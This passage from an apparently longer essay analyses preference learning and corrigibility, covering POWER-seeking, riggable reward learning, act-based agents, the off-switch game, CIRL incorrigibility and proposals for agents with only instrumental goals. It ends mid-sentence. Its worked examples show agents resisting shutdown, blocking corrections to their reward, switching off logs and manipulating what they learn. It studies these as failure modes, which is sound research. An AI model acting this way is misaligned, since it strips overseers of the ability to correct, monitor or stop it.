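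A developer with a limited budget also has to decide where to collect demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose from a fixed set of environments. The program first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

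The error in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments there are. Some error may remain permanently in environments outside the set. In experiments, Villin and colleagues learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods they tested. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Any further mistakes by the expert add to the error.

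In all these results, only the terminal preferences transfer. The system then has to recalculate the instrumental preferences from the reward and a model of the new environment. A system that has learned only instrumental preferences needs ones that hold in many situations.

### Preferences that hold for many goals

Convergent instrumental goals such as money, health and free time help with so many plans that a person's wish for them can survive a complete change of terminal preferences. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure this by averaging the value of a state over many possible reward functions $R$:

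$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can't change that it is already there. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives three cases from the paper.

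| Where the agent is | What it can do next | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| A state it can't leave, such as being shut down | Stay | 0.50 |
| A state with a neighbour it can visit but not stay in | Stay, or alternate between the two | 0.59 |
| A state with a neighbour it can stay in | Settle in whichever of the two is better | 0.67 |

The agent in the first row has to accept its state's reward, which averages 0.5. The agent in the third row can pick the better of two random rewards, which averages two-thirds. If it could settle in any of $n$ states after one step, its average reward would be $n/(n+1)$. Losing one of ten such options would lower that average by less than 0.01, while losing one of two would lower it by 0.17. Losing any single option therefore weakens a preference for keeping many options open much less than it weakens a preference for one particular route.

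Reversible choices have little effect on POWER. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. The large differences come from steps that the agent can't undo, the same kind of step that made small changes in the environment so harmful.

Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. These symmetries occur in many environments where the agent can be shut down. The theorems describe optimal policies, and the authors leave trained systems to future work. POWER also depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal included is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER.

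When we learn a person's preferences, the relevant average is over the goals that this person might plausibly have. Even a preference for something useful for many of those goals can stop being valid when the environment changes. A currency collapse, for example, makes money useless for almost every goal at once. An option can also be valuable on average but not to this person. An assistant that doesn't know which dessert Alice will want should keep both in the freezer, but once she has decided, keeping the other one only takes up space.

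### Means that become ends

Repeatedly using a means to an end can also change a person's terminal preferences. After years of eating vegetables for her health, Alice may come to enjoy them. Suppose the taste is now worth 3 to her instead of −1, while ice cream is still worth 2. A new pill then gives her the whole health benefit whatever she eats. An assistant that relies on her old preferences will expect her to choose vegetables only 5% of the time and will stop cooking them, but she would choose them 73% of the time.

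The assistant correctly recorded why Alice started eating vegetables, but the record later became wrong, even though she chose vegetables most of the time both before and after. Only a test that removes the health benefit could reveal the change, and a developer would have to repeat it from time to time. A terminal preference can also become instrumental. A child who loves playing the piano may, a few years later, practise only for exams and be glad to stop when they are over.

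Not every means comes to be valued for its own sake. Many people work for decades in jobs they never grow to love. The essay *Value systematization* describes strategies as means that people typically drop when those means stop being useful. If people always did so, a developer could learn their terminal preferences once and then update only the instrumental ones.

It is unclear whether a system should treat every acquired preference as terminal. Someone who starts saving money to support a family may come to enjoy the growing balance so much that the family goes without things it needs. Someone else may befriend a colleague to get ahead at work and come to care about the friendship itself. In both cases a means has become an end, and the counterfactual test gives the same result, but most people would see the first change as a mistake and the second as an improvement.

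One could also ask whether the person approves of the change when they know how it came about. That is a preference about preferences, and none of the choice models discussed so far has a term for it. Alice might also keep choosing vegetables out of habit for a few weeks after the pill arrives, so it would be sensible to wait before concluding that she likes them.

### Learning that the system can influence

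To keep up with such changes, a system has to continue learning from people while acting on what it has already learned. It may then be able to get more reward by influencing what it learns. For example, Alice's assistant could get her used to whatever is easiest to cook.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10 if that is the right career, while becoming a doctor is harder and gives 1. The child accepts the first answer it gets. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so reduces its reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking her makes the outcome worse by the standards of either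 career.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn, as in this example. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent is discovering. For instance, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer.

A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should learn to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being the one learned, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

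Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, which uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother. In the table, the mother's answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
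|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer is already known, because the learning process settles on the banker reward only after the agent asks. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the banker reward keeps a 50% probability of being correct as long as it asks nobody.

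Separating instrumental from terminal preferences removes part of this incentive. If Alice's assistant holds her terminal preferences fixed and recalculates the instrumental ones from medical evidence, it can't change its reward function by changing her mind. If it instead learns her instrumental preferences from her answers, it can influence them by changing her beliefs, for example by convincing her that frozen pizza is healthy. However, fixed terminal preferences can become outdated, because the assistant would never learn that she has come to love vegetables.

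The counterfactual method could in principle handle changes of taste by asking what Alice would want if the assistant had never acted. This would exclude any preference that the assistant had manipulated her into, but it would also exclude her love of a dish that the assistant had introduced her to, because the counterfactual Alice never tasted it.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers would have to define much of the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They would then have less freedom to correct the system later, when they discover mistakes in those definitions.

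## Corrigibility from learning what people want in the short term

People want to be able to inspect, change and shut down their AI systems, mostly because this protects the other things they want. This wish for control is therefore an instrumental preference, and a system could learn it like any other. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari paper, argues that a system that learned this preference and acted on it would be corrigible. Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, he wants systems to learn instrumental preferences.

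### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning. In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing these after the person's death, through subgoals the person would never have chosen. In narrow value learning, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones.

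An ambitious assistant might conclude that Alice wants a long life above all and start planning her move to a city with better hospitals. A narrow one would instead learn that she wants vegetables tonight and tell her if the shop had run out.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and the system would have to extend those answers to radically unfamiliar situations. He says it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version mostly involves matters where people can recognise a mistake.

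He also raises an objection to the narrow version. A sufficiently clever machine could plan for the long term much better than people can, and a system that only helps with people's own subgoals seems to waste this ability. He replies that some instrumental preferences are very broad, such as wanting to acquire resources, to understand the world better and to stay in effective control of the AI systems one deploys. A system could use all its ingenuity on these and let people decide what the resources are for. But in a new situation, it is hard to see how a system could trade one resource for another without a rough idea of their eventual use, so a narrow learner probably needs some knowledge of terminal preferences.

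In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano groups narrow value learners with two similar designs. Arbital describes an approval-directed agent as taking the action the user would most approve of, an imitation learner as taking the one the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner as taking the one the user would prefer. These actions can differ. For example, Alice might tell her assistant to cook vegetables because she has never heard of healthy ice cream, but approve even more if it suggested she try some.

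### From wanting control to accepting correction

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word broadly. A corrigible system helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in control of their resources. His argument has four steps:

1. People want to stay informed about their AI systems and able to correct them.
2. A system that learns people's short-term preferences will learn this one too.
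3. A system that acts on these preferences will accept correction, because people want it to.
4. If the system has learned the preferences slightly wrong, it will still help people fix the errors.

On this account, when someone presses the off button, the system shuts down because that person wants it to. The button press doesn't have to provide new evidence, and nobody has to balance the system's incentives. Christiano thinks act-based agents are generally an exception to the usual argument about convergent instrumental goals, according to which almost any system will protect its goals from modification. His reason is that people also have preferences about whether the system protects its goals.

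### What the wish for control depends on

Christiano claims only that such a system will be corrigible if people want it to be. Control is a convergent instrumental goal, so people should still want it after most changes in what they ultimately want. But whether they want it also depends on what they believe about the system.

Suppose Alice would lose 100 points from an undetected fault, and she believes there is a 5% chance of one. Supervision that would catch the fault is worth 5 points to her. If supervising takes 2 points' worth of effort, she will do it. If she comes to believe the chance is 1%, supervision is worth only 1 point and she will stop, even if the real chance is still 5%. A system that serves her wishes will then accept less supervision, although she needs as much as before.

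Christiano could reply that people don't want their AI systems to mislead them either, so a system that serves their preferences wouldn't talk them out of supervising it. This reply addresses a system that deliberately gives false reassurance, but not one that is mistaken about its own reliability.

People may also have no settled view for the system to learn. *Humans are not agents* describes a person whose short-term preferences imply living forever but whose long-term preference is to die after a century. Whoever arranges this person's schedule can influence which preference the person settles on by choosing which of two philosophers the person meets. An assistant that manages what Alice reads about AI could similarly influence how much control she wants.

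### Whether comparisons reveal it

A reward model can learn that people want to keep control of an agent only from comparisons in which raters can see the difference that control makes. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job in two ways. One keeps a log of everything the agent did, which is worth 5 points to the raters because it helps them catch mistakes. The other switches the log off and finishes sooner, which is worth 1 point. Raters who know about the log prefer the logged version by 4 points and choose it 98% of the time. Raters who see only the finished program and the time taken prefer the faster version by 1 point and choose it 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the second group's choices learns to reward switching off the log.

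Developers could deliberately include such pairs and tell raters about the log. An approval-directed agent depends on the more direct question of how happy the person would be if it took a particular action. Nobody has measured how often ordinary comparison data contain information about control, and chatbot raters usually see only the replies.

Christiano expects the preference to be easy to learn once people are asked about it. A system doesn't need an accurate model of someone to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano replies that it is easier to recognise that a proposed action would mislead someone than to invent the deception. This is plausible when the system has a description of the plan that includes the deception, but the raters in the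 logging example had no such description. Christiano also limits the claim mostly to situations like those in training, and regards failures in unfamiliar situations as a problem for any approach that uses machine learning.

### Narrow and short-term preferences

"Narrow" and "short-term" describe different properties of a preference, although *Act based agents* uses them almost interchangeably. In its chess example, a player may have increasingly broad preferences: to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for their research team, and to live a fulfilling life. Broader preferences often have longer time horizons, but not always. Wanting to stay in control of AI systems is instrumental and could last for decades, while wanting ice cream now is short-term and terminal.

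Christiano's argument relies on people's preferences about what the system does next, based on all the consequences they expect. If a system instead served only people's terminal preferences about the next few minutes, it would give Alice ice cream every night and have little reason to shut down to keep people safe next year. Short-horizon preferences are less sensitive to small changes in the environment, but control is valuable mainly over the long term.

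Corrigibility also depends on whether the system follows the preferences people express or the ones they would have after careful thought. Someone who panics and presses the off button while the system is landing a plane might, on reflection, want it to finish. A system that acts on its prediction of people's considered views will sometimes be right to ignore the button. If its prediction is wrong, it will ignore the button when people most need the button to work.

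### Maximising a learned reward

Even a system that has learned that people want to stay in control might gain by disabling the learning process. Suppose its current reward model assigns 10 points a day to its present job, and people are about to correct the model so that the system moves to another job, which the current model scores at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, blocking the correction preserves 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points under the current model. If people dislike the blocking, the model may subtract points for it, but the penalty has to exceed 100 to outweigh the gain, or 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

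An act-based agent avoids this calculation by treating people's judgement of an action as its total value, with the consequences already included. If people rate blocking the correction at −50 and an ordinary day's work at 10, the agent does the work. Later workdays can't offset the −50 because the agent doesn't add their ratings to the score. In effect, it treats the learned score as an advantage rather than as a reward to be summed over time. Training a chatbot on single replies comes close to this, but training on long tasks with a fitted reward at every step does not.

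Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval is still a kind of maximisation, and a wide enough search may find actions that score well only because the prediction is wrong. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether such agents differ from goal-directed ones at all. Christiano himself writes that it's "not entirely clear what the key difference is".

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes explains that a system that maximises the evaluation people will eventually give can gain by deceiving or brainwashing them. If people as they are now evaluate the plan in advance instead, the system is supposed to avoid brainwashing them because such a plan generally gets a low score.

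Byrnes describes two unsolved problems with this arrangement. People can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans a system would consider, so the system needs a learned substitute for those people, which may judge plans differently than they would. The substitute also can't evaluate a plan that involves science the people don't understand. Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to win the friend's approval with a trick, even one the friend would never discover, because they imagine how the friend would judge the trick. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way, but Byrnes says he has no plan for building an AI that does.

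The limit on what the substitute understands also limits foresight. According to *Act based agents*, these systems have only as much foresight as their users, which is part of what makes them safe. Christiano hopes users can keep up by consulting other AI systems and by spending days on decisions that an AI makes in seconds.

### Errors that correct themselves

Christiano thinks the learned preferences only have to be roughly right, because even a rough model of people implies that they would like the model to improve. A system with such a model will ask questions, avoid manipulating people, and try to give any successor it builds the overseer's preferences instead of its own flawed copy of them. He compares the right behaviour to the centre of a huge crater, which every starting point in the crater eventually leads to.

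This seems right for most errors, such as a wrong estimate of how much Alice likes vegetables, but not for errors about people's wish for control. If a system wrongly learns that people prefer the log switched off, it has no reason to expect them to want to correct this belief, and switching off the log removes the record that would have shown them the mistake. The argument therefore requires the system to recover from errors about this particular preference too, but doesn't establish that it would. Christiano calls his account "not at all formal", and it includes no experiments.

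### The off-switch game

Christiano contrasts his proposal with systems that share people's long-term values and accept correction only as a means of achieving them. He argues that if the values differ even slightly, the system and its overseer become adversaries. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of deference, in which the system also accepts correction only as a means of achieving people's values.

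In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's payoff, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that $U$ is equally likely to be +10 or −8. Acting immediately is worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1 on average. A person who knows what they want will allow the action when it is worth 10 and press the switch when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is fully rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

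The robot waits because the person's choice is evidence about whether the action is good. If the switch were equally likely to be triggered whether the action was good or bad, as with a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

People make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $q$. Waiting is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8q = 5 - 9q$$

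This is more than 1 as long as the person errs less than 44% of the time, but that limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.02 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 8.90 |

With a 10% error rate, the robot stops waiting once its confidence exceeds about 88%. This is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot applies the same rule when its confidence is misplaced.

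For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive a general formula for the advantage of waiting:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and its slope $\dot\pi$ measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's worth. A correction is a choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were. If the robot has no uncertainty, the first term is zero.

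A developer can't simply make the robot very uncertain, because it would then act on poor estimates of what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly as large as its evidence justified. Preserving its incentive to wait sacrificed more value in these simulations when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

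*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when people are not fully rational, and concludes that machine learning models that ignore uncertainty may lead a system to disable its off switch. A standard reward model outputs a single number without indicating how likely it is to be wrong, so an agent that trusts that number is like a robot in the game that is certain of $U$.

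### When the robot has finished learning

In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could change the result. Suppose the robot can disable the switch and find out whether $U$ is +10 or −8 before deciding whether to act. If investigating reduces the robot's payoff by $c$, its expected payoff is $5 - c$, compared with $5 - 9q$ for waiting. With a 10% error rate ($q = 0.1$), the robot prefers to investigate alone whenever $c$ is below 0.9.

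Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to a robot that learns the wrong thing, an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to consult people only until it knows their favourite colour. Because it can foresee this, its best plan is to avoid shutdown now, learn the colour and make the paperclips.

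Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied in the same exchange that a well-designed system would never give zero probability to what people really want, so it wouldn't become certain of something so wrong. He added that continuing to observe can also do harm. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, so it would have reason to let people decide about that too. And if its final estimate left people with only 0.1% less than they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

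Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects that no further evidence is worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also pointed out that even a perfect learning rule would only make it unnecessary to stop the AI, and wouldn't ensure that people could.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence can correct. Conflating instrumental and terminal preferences gives some reason to expect this. A program that assumes the wrong choice model assigns zero probability to the correct explanation of people's answers, so it can never learn that explanation. Russell's reply works only for a system that considers many possible choice models, including one close to correct.

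### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming mistake can remove an AI's incentive to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. The person tells the AI what to do, and the AI uses the instruction to work out which value the risky action has.

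One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the −50 as +54. It therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and prefers it to the safe one whatever the person wants. The system is still uncertain and still learns from the person, but nothing the person tells it can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the result is a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative and the person would be better off without the system.

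Carey then adds a shutdown instruction and tries several ways to make it work.

| Design | Average result with the best human instructions |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the shutdown instruction | Negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the situation in which people can give the instruction | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it also shuts down when it works properly |
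| As above, but shutting down pays what the system would otherwise have expected, and avoidance costs a little | Positive |
| The same payment, but avoidance brings a small benefit | Negative |

The designs in the last two rows use utility indifference, which compensates the system for the reward it loses by shutting down. In these designs, whether this works depends on a trivial detail of the environment, such as whether the system can find another use for the parts of its off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a related approach. It has the system predict the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without losing any reward, then uses this prediction to set the reward for accepting the update. According to the paper, this makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance.

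The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct, so Carey's example doesn't contradict it. But people need an off switch mainly when something in the system is wrong, and the theorem offers no guarantee in those cases. Carey therefore prefers designs in which shutdown depends on one small module that developers can verify, instead of on the whole reward model.

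Even without such errors, the guarantee requires strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The second condition is demanding because people often want to stop a system precisely when they have observed something it hasn't.

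Christiano's act-based agents depend less on understanding people's ultimate goals, because they can learn directly that people want a working off switch. But a sign error in the part of the reward model that covers this preference would do just as much damage. Both approaches still need a shutdown mechanism that works when the learned preferences are wrong.

### Rewarding the steps towards shutdown

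A system can also learn to value shutdown in the wrong way. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, people want the shutdown for its own sake, but the system keeps running to collect credit for the steps towards it. Even a little credit for those steps can be enough to keep it running.

Suppose that shutting down earns 10 points once, after which the system earns nothing. Just before that, the system reaches a state in which it has saved its work and closed its connections. This state is worth nothing in itself, but the fitted reward gives the system $\delta$ points for every step it spends there. Shutting down after one step earns $\delta + 10\gamma$, while staying forever earns $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is better whenever

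$$\delta > 10(1-\gamma)$$

The more weight the system gives to the future, the smaller the error $\delta$ that keeps it running. With a discount factor of 0.9, it stays on if $\delta$ is more than 1, and with a discount factor of 0.99, it stays on if $\delta$ is more than 0.1.

The system values being nearly off, and it has to keep running to stay in that state. Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation for its own sake, but in this calculation running earns nothing by itself. Training the system to dislike being on would therefore address the wrong preference. Rewarding only the change in value, as potential-based shaping does, would remove the benefit of waiting.

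People rarely want a shutdown for its own sake. They usually want it as a means of preventing harm. A reward model that treats shutdown as an end in itself could reward the system for being shut down, and the system might then misbehave so that someone presses the button. An act-based agent with an accurate model of people's preferences would avoid both provoking a shutdown and delaying one. People who are satisfied with its work don't want it to give them a reason to press the button, and people who have asked it to shut down would rather it did so now than waited another minute.

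## Giving an AI only instrumental goals

Off switches and learned wishes for control are both meant to restrain a system that has goals of its own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, suggest changing the goals instead, so that the AI wants everything only as a means. They think such an AI would be corrigible because anyone pursuing a means has a reason not to disrupt the rest of the plan. The argument works well for agents that share a final goal, but much less well for others.

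### From a cake to a restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell begin with someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But they have to go out and buy cocoa powder first, and smashing the eggs on the way out would be a problem because they still need them for the cake. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, and it comes with an unstated constraint not to make the other steps much harder. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes a related point, that a subgoal late in a long plan must not interfere with the goals above it.

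In the next example, the cake is one order in a busy restaurant, and the chef's terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so should protect any ingredient or tool that a likely dish might need. Other chefs also use the kitchen, so this chef should put the eggs back where they will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are. According to Wentworth and Lorell, instrumental goals therefore come with constraints to avoid obstructing a wide range of other subgoals, to be predictable and to make information available.

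Suppose a cake made with two eggs is worth 6 to the restaurant and a richer one made with five eggs is worth 8. Each egg left in the fridge is worth 1, because somebody will probably order an omelette. Someone who cares only about the cake uses five eggs. The chef, who chooses by action value, uses two, because the richer cake adds 2 but takes three more eggs, which are worth 3 in the fridge. Planning properly for the restaurant's success is therefore enough to produce these constraints, without a separate rule about leaving eggs for others.

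### From a shared goal to everyone's goals

So far, the chefs help one another because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such a chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city, so they extend the argument using convergent instrumental goals. If nearly everyone in the restaurant needs clean plates, counter space and money, a chef who avoids using these up will rarely interfere with the others, whatever they ultimately want. Similarly, an AI that avoided using up the world's most widely useful resources would be corrigible towards people in general. They suggest that such an AI might not need a terminal goal at all.

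The conclusion depends on this step from a shared goal to everyone's goals, and the restaurant example doesn't support it. The chef can infer from convergence which things other people need, but that doesn't give the chef a reason to leave them alone. The chef could equally use that knowledge to grab them first, as Wentworth and Lorell say a chef might if the cake were a terminal goal. The chef in the restaurant holds back because of the shared goal, which the proposed AI wouldn't have.

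The formal definitions show the same gap. If the reward is zero everywhere and the discount factor is below 1, the value of every state is also zero. Making the goals circular doesn't help. One commenter on the proposal imagined an agent that wants A in order to get B, and B in order to get A. Then

$$V(A) = \gamma V(B) = \gamma^2 V(A)$$

which is possible only if $V(A) = 0$. An AI without terminal goals therefore has to get its values from somewhere else, presumably from what other agents want. Averaging value over many possible goals, as POWER does, would give it values above zero. But an agent that maximised its own POWER would collect options for itself, so the average would have to cover what *others* can achieve.

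### Seized resources and a missing owner

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who agreed that a mind should make its own parts corrigible, much as a body needs limbs that obey it. The commenter thought the important question was whether people can build an AI that still obeys like a limb once it is vastly more powerful than its supervisors. The commenter also objected that the restaurant story leaves out the owner, who steers the chefs towards the right end, and that two agents that know they share an end will want to coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental.

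The commenter predicted that an AI with only convergent instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Such an AI would seem to have no reason to let anyone else use its resources.

The authors replied that the idea concerns subgoals rather than subagents. They picture each instrumental goal as an optimisation problem with constraints that protect the other subgoals, and they hope that many different terminal goals lead to roughly the same constraints. An AI that kept to those constraints could build batteries and robots on a large scale, but only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and it would make what it built easy for others to use. This describes how an agent with the right constraints would behave, but doesn't explain why an agent with no stake in other people's plans would have them.

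The reply did persuade the commenter that the constraints might be worth identifying. An agent can protect its final goal in two ways. It can check each action against the goal beforehand, or it can limit itself to local, reversible actions that are unlikely to ruin anything. Checking becomes very demanding when many subgoals are in progress at once. An agent with no final goal couldn't check its actions this way, so it would have to rely on the limits, which don't require one.

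But the commenter expected limits to be either brittle or crippling. Cooking an egg is irreversible, so a chef who could do only reversible things would never cook. If the rule allows small irreversible steps, a clever optimiser may find a harmful plan made of such steps. According to the commenter, a corrigible agent avoids this problem because it stops and asks its principal, the person or group it answers to, when an action looks unusually hard to undo. The proposed AI has nobody in particular to ask, which the commenter saw as a major difference.

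### Prices instead of prohibitions

Another commenter replaced the constraints with prices. An AI too limited to plan every robot's movements jointly could simulate a market, with prices for iron ore, robot time, noise and anything else that one plan takes from another. Being corrigible would then mean respecting a system of imaginary property rights. The authors accepted this version, saying that they didn't particularly expect hard constraints and that a way of dividing up property rights should be common to many final goals.

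Prices solve the problem of paralysis by letting the chef break eggs whenever the result is worth more than the eggs are worth to everyone else. If eggs cost 1 each, the chef won't buy three more to add 2 to a cake's value, but will buy them to add 6 to a wedding cake's value.

A third commenter explained the mathematics behind this. Any problem of allocating scarce resources has a companion problem whose solution is a set of prices, and people trading at those prices reach an efficient allocation. The result requires that people want more of a good rather than less, and that one person's demand not depend on what others have. Social networks break the second condition, because each is worth more the more people use it. If two networks are equally good, there are two solutions, because everyone might join either one. If people want a handbag only while it is exclusive, prices may never settle.

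Finding the prices may also be harder than doing without them. The critic who worried about paralysis doubted that an AI could put a price on damage to its reputation among people who respond in complicated ways, and thought caution might be easier. Arbital notes that the most efficient chess programs have not historically been collections of agents bidding against each other.

A more serious problem is ownership. "Efficient" means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, so an allocation in which one agent owns nearly everything can be efficient. An AI can learn from prices what it should pay for the eggs, but it also needs to know who owns them. The authors hope that many final goals lead to the same answer, but they don't derive this. One commenter had informally tried something similar by splitting personal goals into smaller and smaller subgoals, but these didn't look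 like natural units that other goals would share. The commenter considered this weak evidence.

### Renovations, squirrels and enemies

Sometimes a good plan obstructs other people's work. One commenter pointed out that a head chef may close the restaurant to add seats and replace the ovens, which stops every other chef from cooking. If the closure lasts two months and takings are 20% higher afterwards, the restaurant recovers its losses ten months after reopening. An agent that must never make other subgoals much harder would refuse to renovate. An agent that weighed the harm to other subgoals against the benefits could agree, but it would need to know that the chefs' lost months matter less than the restaurant's later success, and that knowledge again comes from the final goal.

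Another commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others saw no harm in it because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter thought of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Quiet is useful for many of the things squirrels want, but an AI will protect it only if squirrels count among the agents whose goals matter. Someone replied by comparing squirrels to cockroaches, whose lives the rules of a well-run kitchen do little to protect. The same person suggested a more modest benefit, that developers might need to specify only a broad region of acceptable goals instead of one exact goal. This seems right to me, but developers would still have to choose whose goals count, which is part of what the proposal was meant to avoid.

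Predictability and openness are useful among colleagues, but a commenter who had once had a similar idea concluded that the argument fails for policing and war. An agent facing an enemy does better if it is hard to predict, trusts people less and quickly gathers resources from elsewhere. Weapons also destroy whatever is nearby. Someone else replied that AI systems could still safely do alignment research, which involves far less conflict. That would be valuable, but it limits the proposal to cooperative work.

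The discussion ends with the objection that the reasoning fails once any agent has a decisive advantage, because other agents' goals no longer constrain it. This objection defeats the proposal if the AI respects others only because they can obstruct it. It matters less if the AI has learned the constraints directly through training, as the authors intend. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether such training is possible.

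### Attainable utility preservation

Commenters noticed that the proposal resembles attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). AUP keeps the terminal goal and adds a penalty for changing what else the agent could achieve. It is meant to limit the damage when developers specify the reward wrongly, because correcting the reward later does not help if the agent has already destroyed something the right reward requires.

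*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty. Developers choose several auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ and a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. For each $R_i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most it could earn under that reward after taking action $a$. If these values are positive, it then maximises

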